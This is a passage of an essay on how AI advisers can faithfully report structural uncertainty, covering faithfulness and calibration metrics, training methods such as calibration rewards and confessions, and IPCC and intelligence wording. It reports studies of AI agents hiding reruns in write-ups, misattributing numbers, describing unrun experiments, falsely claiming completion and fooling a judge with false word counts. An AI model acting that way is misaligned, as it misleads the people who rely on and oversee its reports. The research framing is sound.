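faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|.

Suppose the adviser states without hedging that the subsidy raises employment, so dec is 1, and 5 out of 20 repeated answers contradict this. Then conf is 0.75, and the faithfulness of the response is also 0.75. If the adviser had instead used a phrase that readers take to mean a 75% chance, faithfulness would be 1.

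Averaging faithfulness over assertions can hide overconfidence in the one that matters. If the same report also contained nine firm statements about the scheme's budget that the adviser would always repeat, its faithfulness would rise to 0.975, but the claim about employment would be just as overconfident.

A model that is nearly always sure of its answers could also score well by never hedging. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which averages faithfulness within bands of intrinsic confidence and gives every band equal weight. If a model never hedges, its faithfulness at confidence v is 1 − (1 − v) = v, which averages 0.5 over v from 0 to 1. They treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, and report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

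However, such a model can score higher than 0.5. If it worded every answer as an even chance, dec would always be 0.5. The average distance between 0.5 and v is 0.25, so the model would score 0.75. That is better than the leading models, yet readers could not tell from its wording which answers it was sure of. A cMFG score therefore needs to come with a measure of whether wording and confidence rise and fall together.

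*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 models, which are now fairly old. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average cMFG scores were between 0.36 and 0.54, and the models worded many answers firmly even when they were very uncertain. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across the sets of questions was between -0.22 and 0.23, which is weak at best.

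These scores depend on how people usually understand hedging words. A model might instead use "probably" in its own consistent way, which readers could learn. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated each model's average confidence in the sentences where it used a given phrase, then checked whether that average held for other questions. For GPT-5, the average was off by 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on other kinds. So a minister who had learned what an adviser meant by "probably" in transport reports couldn't assume that it meant the same in an employment report.

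### Faithful, calibrated and still wrong

A model that always gives the same wrong answer, and states it firmly, is perfectly faithful to its own confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". Calibration instead compares stated confidence with how often the answers are right, so a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure.

A model's confidence can be calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the opposite example, in which someone who assigns 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one separates the two perfectly but is hugely overconfident.

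Improving one of these properties can damage another. When Liu and colleagues applied two techniques for improving calibration to four models, the models' cMFG scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Part of this fall may come from the scoring. If a model's answers cover every level of confidence, the formula can't give less than 0.25, so the lowest scores suggest that some confidence bands contained no answers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a modified score that covers only the range of confidence a model shows.

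An adviser that answers only when it is sure can make fewer errors, but it can also withhold many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was about as good as current ones at separating right answers from wrong ones. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. They conclude that models should give uncertain answers and hedge them. This seems sensible when advising a minister too, since a hedged answer about displacement is more useful than no answer.

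Checking an adviser's calibration requires many similar questions with known answers, and nobody has those for a national job subsidy. A researcher can measure intrinsic confidence without knowing the right answer, but Yona and colleagues limit their argument to factual questions with clear answers and exclude contested claims. Asking an adviser a contested question twenty times mainly reveals which side it tends to take.

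### What the adviser did and left out

A report is faithful to the analysis if it correctly describes what the adviser ran, where each number came from, and what the adviser tried and dropped. A complete set of files records all this, so an outsider can check the report against them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI with two agents, which ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. Both struggled. They reran nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measurements.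 Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye found nothing directly untrue in these passages, but the agents had left out that their methods did little, already existed, or both. An AI analyst could likewise mislead a minister about the subsidy without writing anything false, if it fitted Models A, B and C but reported only the 8,000 jobs from Model A.

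Agents don't always do this. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the raw model output and all the code behind two papers written by agents, and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Both studies are small, and it might matter that only Epoch AI's agents had a score to beat. An adviser would be in a similar position if the minister had already announced how many jobs the subsidy will create.

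Agents don't only search without disclosing it; they also attribute real numbers to the wrong analysis. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and a language model checked whether each paper was an honest account of the work. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents failed on all of theirs.

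*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. Outright cheating, such as writing results directly into the code, was very rare.

This kind of error is particularly harmful when the doubt is about the model. Suppose the adviser writes that the subsidy creates 8,000 jobs "after allowing for displacement". The number is in its files, but it comes from Model A, which ignores displacement. The minister would conclude that the adviser had dealt with the main objection to the scheme. A program that only checked whether 8,000 appeared in the files would miss the error. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, such a check accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

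The researchers built a stricter program that also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified to the correct result. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and the reviewers could trace most of the others too. A ministry could use such a program to decide which numbers a person should check, but shouldn't treat an uncertified number as false. The pass rates for whole papers are also uncertain. A second company's model graded 30 of the papers and passed twice as many of them as the original judge had.

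Some agents describe checks that they never ran. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found that AI-written papers described several auxiliary experiments that were never run, even though the writing agent was explicitly told not to include any such experiments. They were mostly in the supporting analysis, where reviewers are less likely to look than in the main results. An AI adviser would describe its robustness checks in the same part of a policy report, so an invented check could make the estimate look as if it had held up under a different model.

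An adviser may also be mistaken about whether it has finished. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of the programming agent Claude Code, run with ten different models, in which 641 of 849 failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. These messages may be honest mistakes, but they would mislead a minister either way. The best protection is a log that the agent can't edit. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested AI research systems for selective reporting by requiring a log of every trial. A ministry could learn from such a log that the adviser had fitted Model C and dropped it, but not that Model C existed if the adviser had never tried it.

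### What economists disagree about

A report that is faithful to the disagreement must include the rival models that informed people defend, whether or not the adviser ran them. For an adviser that summarises research, this mostly means keeping the qualifications researchers attached to their findings.

Language models often drop the limits that researchers place on their conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models stated the conclusions more broadly than the researchers had, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written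 by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

A small change of wording in a summary can hide a structural assumption. A study might find that a subsidy "raised employment at subsidised firms in two regions". If the summary becomes "job subsidies raise employment", the minister can no longer tell that the researchers didn't count jobs at competing firms. The words "at subsidised firms" were the only sign that the study was an example of Model A.

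Researchers can test a language model directly when experts have stated how confident they are. For example, they could remove the scientists' confidence levels from statements in an IPCC report and ask the model to supply them. If the model gave high confidence to statements that the scientists had rated low, its summaries would probably understate the scientists' doubts too. The report would have to be newer than the model's training data, because the model might otherwise repeat levels it had memorised.

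Such a test is possible only because the IPCC's scientists have already assessed how far the evidence agrees. Nobody has done this for a new job subsidy, so the adviser would have to infer from published studies how much experts disagree, and counting those studies could mislead. If nine out of ten studies used Model A because data on competitors are hard to get, an adviser that reported "90% of studies find large gains" would describe the literature correctly but greatly understate the doubt about displacement. Experts can also all be wrong, as the oil forecasters were in 1980, and a report faithful to their disagreement would then repeat their shared mistake.

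### Four reports on the same subsidy

The differences between the three kinds of faithfulness are easiest to see in reports that have one kind and lack another.

| The adviser's report | Matches its own confidence? | Matches its analysis? | Matches the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always uses Model A, and reports "+8,000 jobs, using Model A" | Yes | Yes | No |
| It runs all three models, and reports only Model A's result | Possibly | No | No |
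| It lists forty caveats and gives them equal weight | Unlikely | Possibly | Only nominally |
| It adds standard limitations from a textbook | Only by chance | No | Only by chance |

The adviser that always uses Model A gets a perfect faithfulness score for firm wording, because it would give the same answer in twenty out of twenty runs and so its conf is 1. If it instead wrote that the subsidy "may well" create 8,000 jobs, because it knew that economists worry about displacement, dec might fall to 0.6. Its faithfulness score would then fall to 0.6 too, even though the warning makes the answer more useful.

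Listing forty caveats protects the adviser from blame but doesn't help the minister choose. In the earlier multiverse of twelve specifications, the choice of model explained 98% of the variance, and dropping the largest firms never changed the sign of the effect. A report that gave each choice one line would omit the most important finding, that the choice of model mattered far more. A caveat is informative only if the adviser would have omitted it, or given it less prominence, had the analysis turned out differently.

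This also suggests a test for the textbook limitations. A researcher could have the adviser write one report on Model A's results and another on Model B's. Model B allows for displacement, so if both reports warn that the estimate ignores it, the adviser is reciting the warning. Yona and colleagues similarly worry that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its actual confidence, and they call for tests that can distinguish this from hedging that reflects confidence.

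Displacement is in the textbooks because it is a common problem, so a recited caveat about it can still be true, and a minister would be better off reading it than nothing. But "displacement may affect this result" doesn't indicate how large the effect is. The adviser could know that allowing for displacement cuts the estimate from 8,000 jobs to 2,000 only if it had run Model B or read a study that did something similar.

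### Which kind structural uncertainty requires

Suppose the adviser writes: "Model A leaves out displacement and gives +8,000 jobs. Model B includes it and gives +2,000. Model C adds stronger displacement and taxes, and gives -4,000. We cannot tell from the employment records which is right." This report contains no hedging words, and the adviser might repeat every sentence in every run. Both dec and conf would be close to 1. Yet the report expresses far more doubt about the subsidy than "will probably raise employment" does, and the minister can tell where the doubt comes from.

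A faithful report of structural uncertainty should mainly reflect the disagreement among defensible models. An adviser can do this through the facts it reports, and matching the tone of each sentence to its own confidence is neither necessary nor enough. Yona and colleagues partly agree, since they say that a single confidence score is insufficient and that a model should also identify why it is uncertain. Their score is still useful as a warning, because if an adviser's answers vary between runs, its analysis probably contains a choice that it hasn't disclosed.

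*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a language model that estimates its uncertainty while putting it into words and one that only communicates an estimate from a separate method. The second suits structural uncertainty better, because a multiverse analysis can supply the spread of results, which the language model then has to describe correctly.

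The report must also be faithful to the analysis, or the minister can't trust it. An adviser could invent Model B's results, or present Model A's number as Model B's, and the report would look just as balanced. Someone can catch this by checking the log. No similar record exists for disagreement in the outside world, so someone who knows the subject has to check whether the adviser has left out a serious rival model.

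The two requirements can conflict when the adviser knows of a model it can't run. If the government's records contain nothing about taxes, the adviser should write that it ran Models A and B, that some economists also count the jobs lost to higher taxes, and that it had no data to estimate that loss. Reporting only its own analysis would leave out Model C, and trying to cover the whole debate might lead it to make up an estimate.

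## Whether language models can be trained to report structural uncertainty

Developers can train a language model to state how likely its answers are to be right, and this works well on questions whose answers somebody can check. Training it to report doubt about the models behind its analysis is much harder, because the usual training method needs a right answer to score against. For example, nobody will ever observe what employment would have been without a national job subsidy.

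### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then scores the same as admitting ignorance, so training encourages confident guessing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

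R = c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, the best-known proper scoring rule, meaning a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating what it believes. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it says 0.7, its expected reward is 0.7 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.49. If it says 1, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. With a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

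p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some other proper scoring rules lack this second property. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a badly chosen reward can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the penalty is logarithmic, so that the reward is 1 + ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. A model with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it reports 50% confidence. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence near zero, it gets almost 0. The deliberate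 wrong answer earns more on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues found such behaviour when they trained models on ordinary datasets. The Brier penalty does not create this incentive as long as it has no more weight than the reward for being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both paragraphs from many of them. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty between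 answering and stating its confidence, without changing the reward, lowered its error on the original questions only to 0.34.

An error of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 1. An adviser with this fault might be 70% sure in one run that the subsidy raises employment and 70% sure in another that it lowers employment.

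Later methods have reduced the error further. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also has the model rate its confidence in its own reasoning, and penalises it for giving high confidence to reasoning that led to a wrong answer. On unfamiliar questions, this cut the error from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16 for one model and from 0.22 to 0.17 for a newer one. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score directly to the probabilities a model gives to each confidence number it could write. On the questions used for training, the error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model, so success depends heavily on the starting model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that stating confidence in words has drawbacks and proposes a separate readout instead.

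### Training for hedges and for several answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to choose hedging words that match how consistently they answer. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and measured how often the other samples contradicted each answer. Another model then rewrote the answers with suitable hedges, such as "likely" for 55 to 70% agreement, and they fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers. The method did not require knowing the correct answers. For OLMo2 13B, the faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while accuracy fell by at most a few percentage points.

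That is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model would get by saying every answer had an even chance of being right. The trained model did vary its wording, though. It called more than half of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible", which is not unreasonable given that only 22% of its answers were right.

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong. An AI analyst that uses Model A in 90% of its runs would learn to write that the subsidy "very likely" creates 8,000 jobs.

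In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three different answers, each with its own confidence, which is closer to what an adviser on structural uncertainty needs. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, adding the penalty cut the calibration error for the whole set of answers from 0.13 to 0.02. But the model's first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% when it was trained to give a single diagnosis.

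The method did worse on trivia questions with missing evidence. The model's three answers included the right one in fewer than 30% of cases, but it still tended to divide 100% of its confidence among them, even after training. The calibration error for its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer. An adviser that did the same would divide 100% among Models A, B and C and leave no probability for an error that all three share, such as firms relabelling existing jobs.

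### The argument that this does not carry over

There is a simple argument that RLCR can't be extended to structural uncertainty. Training needs a reward that is highest for honest reports. Since nobody can defend exact weights for the rival models, the adviser should report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. But no scoring rule strictly rewards honest reports of such sets, and many policy questions never get an answer to score the reports against.

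The claim about scoring rules is a theorem. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, consider a forecaster who reports a set of probabilities and is then scored on the report and the outcome. If the adviser allows each subsidy model a weight from 0.1 to 0.7, the chance that the subsidy raises employment ranges from 28% to 87%. Without a single probability, the adviser can't calculate one expected score for each possible report. It can say that one report is at least as good as another only if the expected score is at least as high under every probability in its set. A scoring rule is proper if the honest report is at least as good as every other report in this sense, and strictly proper if it is also better than each of them under at least one probability in the set.

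A short argument shows why no rule can be strictly proper. If an adviser knows nothing about whether employment will rise, its honest report is "0% to 100%". This report has to score at least as well as any other, even at the two ends of the range, where the outcome is certain. It must therefore earn the highest available score whether or not employment rises.

The adviser that believes the probability is between 28% and 87% must earn at least as much from its honest report as from "0% to 100%", which earns the maximum whatever happens. The honest report must therefore earn the maximum for both outcomes too. The same reasoning applies to every other report that leaves both outcomes possible, so they all earn the same and the adviser gains nothing by telling the truth.

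Several philosophers and statisticians had reached similar results earlier. As Singh and colleagues describe them, Seidenfeld and co-authors proved in 2012 that any such rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts beat some honest sets. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler pointed out in 2015 that these compromises can reward false precision, the fault a minister would want training to remove.

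### Keeping the decision rule secret

Singh and colleagues also propose that the decision maker announce a rule for combining the probabilities in the forecaster's set, because the forecaster can't rank its own reports without one. Suppose the minister promises to act on the midpoint of the reported range and to give the adviser a share of the benefit. An honest report then does as well as any other, but "58%" has the same midpoint as "28% to 87%", so it leads to the same decision and the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem remains for any rule announced in advance, as long as the rule never reverses a ranking that holds under every probability in the set.

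Their solution is for the minister to announce only a lottery over scoring rules and to draw one after seeing the report. For example, the minister could pick a random point between the bottom and the top of the reported range, treat it as the probability, and apply the Brier penalty. The adviser works out its expected penalty by applying the same draw to its real beliefs. If it believes the range is 28% to 87% and reports that, the minister's number always matches its own. If it reports 58% instead, the two numbers differ on almost every draw, which adds an average of 0.59²/12, or about 0.03, to the penalty.

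The theorem rules out fixed scoring rules but not random ones, and a developer could in principle build a random one into a reward like RLCR's. Singh and colleagues leave its use in machine learning to future work. Because 0.03 is small compared with the luck in any single outcome, a model would need many resolved forecasts to learn from it. The adviser must also accept the lottery as a guide to its own prospects. And the rule rewards only an honest report of the set the adviser already has, so an adviser that has never considered displacement could honestly report a narrow range.

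### Do structural reports need sets of beliefs?

The argument is weaker where it assumes that the adviser has to report beliefs. "Model A gives +8,000 jobs, Model B +2,000 and Model C -4,000" is a list of results that anyone with the files can check. They can also check the statement that full expansion is best if the average effect is above 1,000 jobs, given the stated payoffs. The theorem doesn't apply to either statement, but it does apply when the adviser adds that "reasonable weights" put the average between -1,600 and +5,600, because those weights are its own judgement.

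A developer can also get sets of probabilities from language models without rewarding the models for reporting them. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, fine-tuned several versions of a model on the same data with different settings. For each possible answer, they recorded the lowest and highest probability that any version gave it. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it lists all the answers that remain possible.

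On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to one answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the text that the questions relied on, the system committed less often, with the rate falling from 87–92% to 65–71%. That is an improvement, but the system still committed to one answer on about two thirds of the questions when its evidence was bad. The versions share a base model and training data, so they could easily agree on an assumption that both learned from the same textbooks.

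The lack of checkable answers is a more serious obstacle, because the random scoring rule, like RLCR, needs an outcome. Developers could train a model on questions that do get answers and hope that the habit carries over to questions that don't. The RLCR results give some support for this, since the error fell by more than half on unfamiliar questions, but those were trivia, science and mathematics questions with known answers.

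Some parts of a policy question do get answers, however, such as whether competitors in the pilot towns lose workers within a year. A developer could collect thousands of such questions about past programmes and train the adviser on them with RLCR, although local pilots would teach it little about nationwide taxes.

### Rewarding disclosure

Developers could also reward an AI adviser for reporting honestly what it did, which is easier to check than the truth about the economy. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes a second report after its main answer. This "confession" lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties or "tough judgement calls". Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main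 answer. An AI analyst's choice between Models A and B would be one such judgement call.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests and breaking instructions. On average, the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it didn't admit must be higher.

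In another experiment, the judging model was bad at counting words. The trained model learned to fool it by labelling sentences with false word counts, but its confessions became more accurate over the same period, and it eventually admitted nearly all of these failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happened because the truth is usually easier to write and verify than a convincing lie. If a lie would fool the judge half the time, and the judge can verify an honest confession more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing honestly.

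This reasoning works best when the model has something definite to admit. "I fitted Model C and left it out" is easy to check against a log, but "I found no serious alternative to Model A" is not. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a sceptical discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that checking a model's claim that nothing is wrong is as hard as checking the original work.

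Barak and colleagues report that models fail to confess more often when they are confused than when they misbehave on purpose. They also warn that a confession may not mention problems that nobody knew to ask about. For example, an analyst that uses Model A because it never considered displacement would not be aware of an omission to confess. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions was worse at detecting influences on an answer, such as a hint, than one that read the model's written reasoning.

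Using this kind of training for policy analysis is only a proposal, because OpenAI's experiments did not involve rival economic models. The judge could read the log of everything the analyst ran and reward the analyst for disclosing each dropped model that would have changed the recommendation. It could also deduct points for irrelevant caveats, so that listing forty of them would score badly.

The main danger is that the analyst might learn to run fewer analyses. If it fits only Model A, it has nothing to disclose and earns the full disclosure reward. Keeping that reward separate from the main analysis, as OpenAI does, should reduce this risk but may not remove it, because both kinds of training change the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a related concern, that training for honesty could make the model worse at its main task. The paper's method puts honest reporting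 in a separate add-on that stays off while the model does that task.

### Training models to describe their own decisions

An AI analyst could also tell the minister why it chose a particular model. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports that language models can describe fairly accurately how much weight they gave to different attributes when making a choice. Training improved these descriptions, and the improvement partly carried over to other kinds of decisions.

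The ability to self-report may depend on model size. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), even small models quickly learned to make decisions according to an invented character's preferences. Only a model with 32 billion parameters began to describe those preferences faithfully, with a score of 0.83, and it did so without training in self-description. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained an add-on to report behaviours that researchers had planted in a model. The add-on's average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier method.

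The preferences in these experiments are much simpler than a choice between economic models, so extending the method to policy analysis is also a proposal. It would be most useful for the problem Miao and colleagues found, in which agents that expected different results questioned different estimates. An analyst might report that it doubted the +8 from Model A because it expected the subsidy to fail. Developers could check that report by rerunning the analyst with the opposite expectation and seeing whether it still looked for displacement.

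Trainers could also ask the analyst how often it would choose Model A if it started again. This question has one correct probability, and trainers can rerun the analyst to get outcomes, so they can score its answer with an ordinary proper scoring rule without knowing how the subsidy affects employment. If the analyst says 60% when the true figure is 90%, its Brier penalty is higher by 0.3², or 0.09, on average than if it had said 90%.

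The minister would learn about the analyst from the answer, not about the economy. But it is still useful to attach a warning like "I would use Model A nine times out of ten, mostly because it is standard practice" to an estimate of 8,000 jobs.

### Using the spread of specifications as a target

Agents can now run a multiverse analysis cheaply, so developers could use its results as training targets. The experiment described here that comes closest to this used the spread of a model's own answers instead. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. They used questions with known answers to convert this spread into a probability of being wrong, then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. On questions like those in training, the model's calibration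 error was 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model trained with the Brier score alone. On school mathematics, which was new to both models, the errors were 3.2% and 33.3%.

A developer could train the adviser to report the spread of estimates across defensible specifications instead of the spread of its own answers. For the subsidy, the targets might be the range of the twelve estimates (-5 to +9) and the share of their variance explained by the choice of model (98%). The adviser would have to state these figures before seeing the multiverse, and its reward would depend on how close its answers were. The theorem about sets doesn't prevent this, because the range is a measured quantity, not a belief that only the adviser knows. Gao and Xiao report a median cost of $56 for their method, so a thousand training examples would cost about $56,000.

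This is also a proposal, and it has a weakness that the original experiment avoided. Jenane and colleagues used right answers to turn spread into a probability of error. Without those answers, the spread shows only how much the specifications disagree. If the government's records contain nothing about taxes and every specification gives between +2 and +8, training on that range would teach the adviser to be confident that the subsidy creates jobs. People who disagree about the policy should therefore help to choose the specifications. The adviser shouldn't choose them itself, since it could make its targets easier to hit by leaving out those that are hardest to predict.

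### Simulated economies with a known structure

Developers could also train the adviser on simulated economies. The subsidy might displace nobody in one economy, take workers from competitors in another, and be funded by taxes that destroy jobs elsewhere in a third. The adviser would see only the records a real government would have, then state how likely each structure was. Because the developers would know the true structure, they could use RLCR without changing the reward. Damani and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they removed paragraphs from their training questions and so knew exactly which evidence was missing.

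The developer has to decide how common each kind of world is in training. If all three structures produce the same records, the best possible report repeats the developer's proportions. An adviser trained on worlds of which 80% have no displacement would learn to say that Model A is 80% likely to be right. The minister would then be relying, probably unknowingly, on proportions the developer chose. Including worlds with a mechanism outside the adviser's list of models would teach it to leave room for "none of these", but the developer would have to guess how many to include.

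Developers could make this dependence visible by training two advisers on different mixtures. Suppose Model A is true in 80% of the first adviser's worlds and 10% of the second's, and Models B and C share the rest equally. If the records can't distinguish between the models, the advisers will report probabilities of 80% and 10% for Model A, and the minister can see that the answer comes from the training. Suppose the government then collects data on competitors, and these data are 20 times as probable under Models B and C as under Model A. The first adviser should now report about 17% for Model A and the second less than 1%. The gap has shrunk from 70 percentage points to 16, which shows how far the new data have settled the question.

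## How to word the report and how readers take it

An adviser that has run all three subsidy models still has to describe the results in a page or two for a busy minister. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have dealt with this problem for decades. Both groups now state how probable something is separately from how good the basis for that judgement is. Doubt about the model mostly belongs in the second statement.

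### Likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave the IPCC's authors two scales. The likelihood scale assigns probability ranges to seven terms. The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and deliberately has no numbers. To choose a level, authors judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report that instead of a confidence level.

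Low confidence in a finding means that the finding is the best anyone can offer at present and that new research could easily change it. This differs from low probability. If an outcome is "unlikely", its opposite must be "likely", but *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) explains that low confidence in a finding doesn't imply high confidence in the opposite.

Several of the rules apply to the subsidy. If an effect could be positive or negative, authors should describe the conditions for each. They shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty and suggest that team members write down their own assessments before discussing them.

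The IPCC kept these scales for its Sixth Assessment Report and doesn't appear to have replaced them for the Seventh. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of the Seventh Report's physical science volume for August to October.

The American rules followed an intelligence failure. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction contained unexplained statements of confidence. Two years later, Congress ordered checks on whether analysts express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, now sets the rules. Under its *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts choose from seven bands of probability. They may add a confidence level, but not in the same sentence as the likelihood.

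| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

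With equal weights on the three models, the subsidy has a 62% chance of raising employment. An IPCC author would call that "about as likely as not", and an American intelligence analyst would call it "likely". If each model's weight can be anything from 0.1 to 0.7, the chance ranges from 28% to 87%, which spans three IPCC terms and four American ones. No single term fits, so the adviser should give the numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer a range of probabilities to a term when authors have enough information to give one.

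ODNI's rules on assumptions are probably more useful for structural uncertainty than either scale. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on, explain how their judgement would change if it is wrong, and name signs that would change their minds. An adviser could follow this rule in two sentences: "This estimate assumes that subsidised firms take no workers from their competitors. If they do, the gain falls from 8,000 jobs to 2,000, or becomes a loss."

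### How readers interpret the terms

People disagree widely about what some of these words mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which interpretations of "possible" ranged from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also varies with the severity of the outcome. People took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even when the two were equally common. A minister might likewise think "possible job losses" more probable than "possible delays" when the adviser meant the same probability for both.

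Readers agree more about some other words. In a survey published by the CIA, analysts most often read "probably" as 75% and policy staff as 70%, and most respondents gave answers close to these. The gap was larger for "highly likely", which analysts most often read as 90% and policy staff as 80%.

Future Earth's *Medium confusion* objects that the IPCC's summary for policymakers gave no numbers for its confidence terms, and that "(high confidence)" after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". Other critics, cited in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, think the panel gives too many probabilities that the evidence can't support and explains too little about the knowledge behind its low-confidence findings. These criticisms are compatible. A bare "low confidence" doesn't reveal whether the problem is a small sample or a missing causal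 link, and a minister would respond differently to each.

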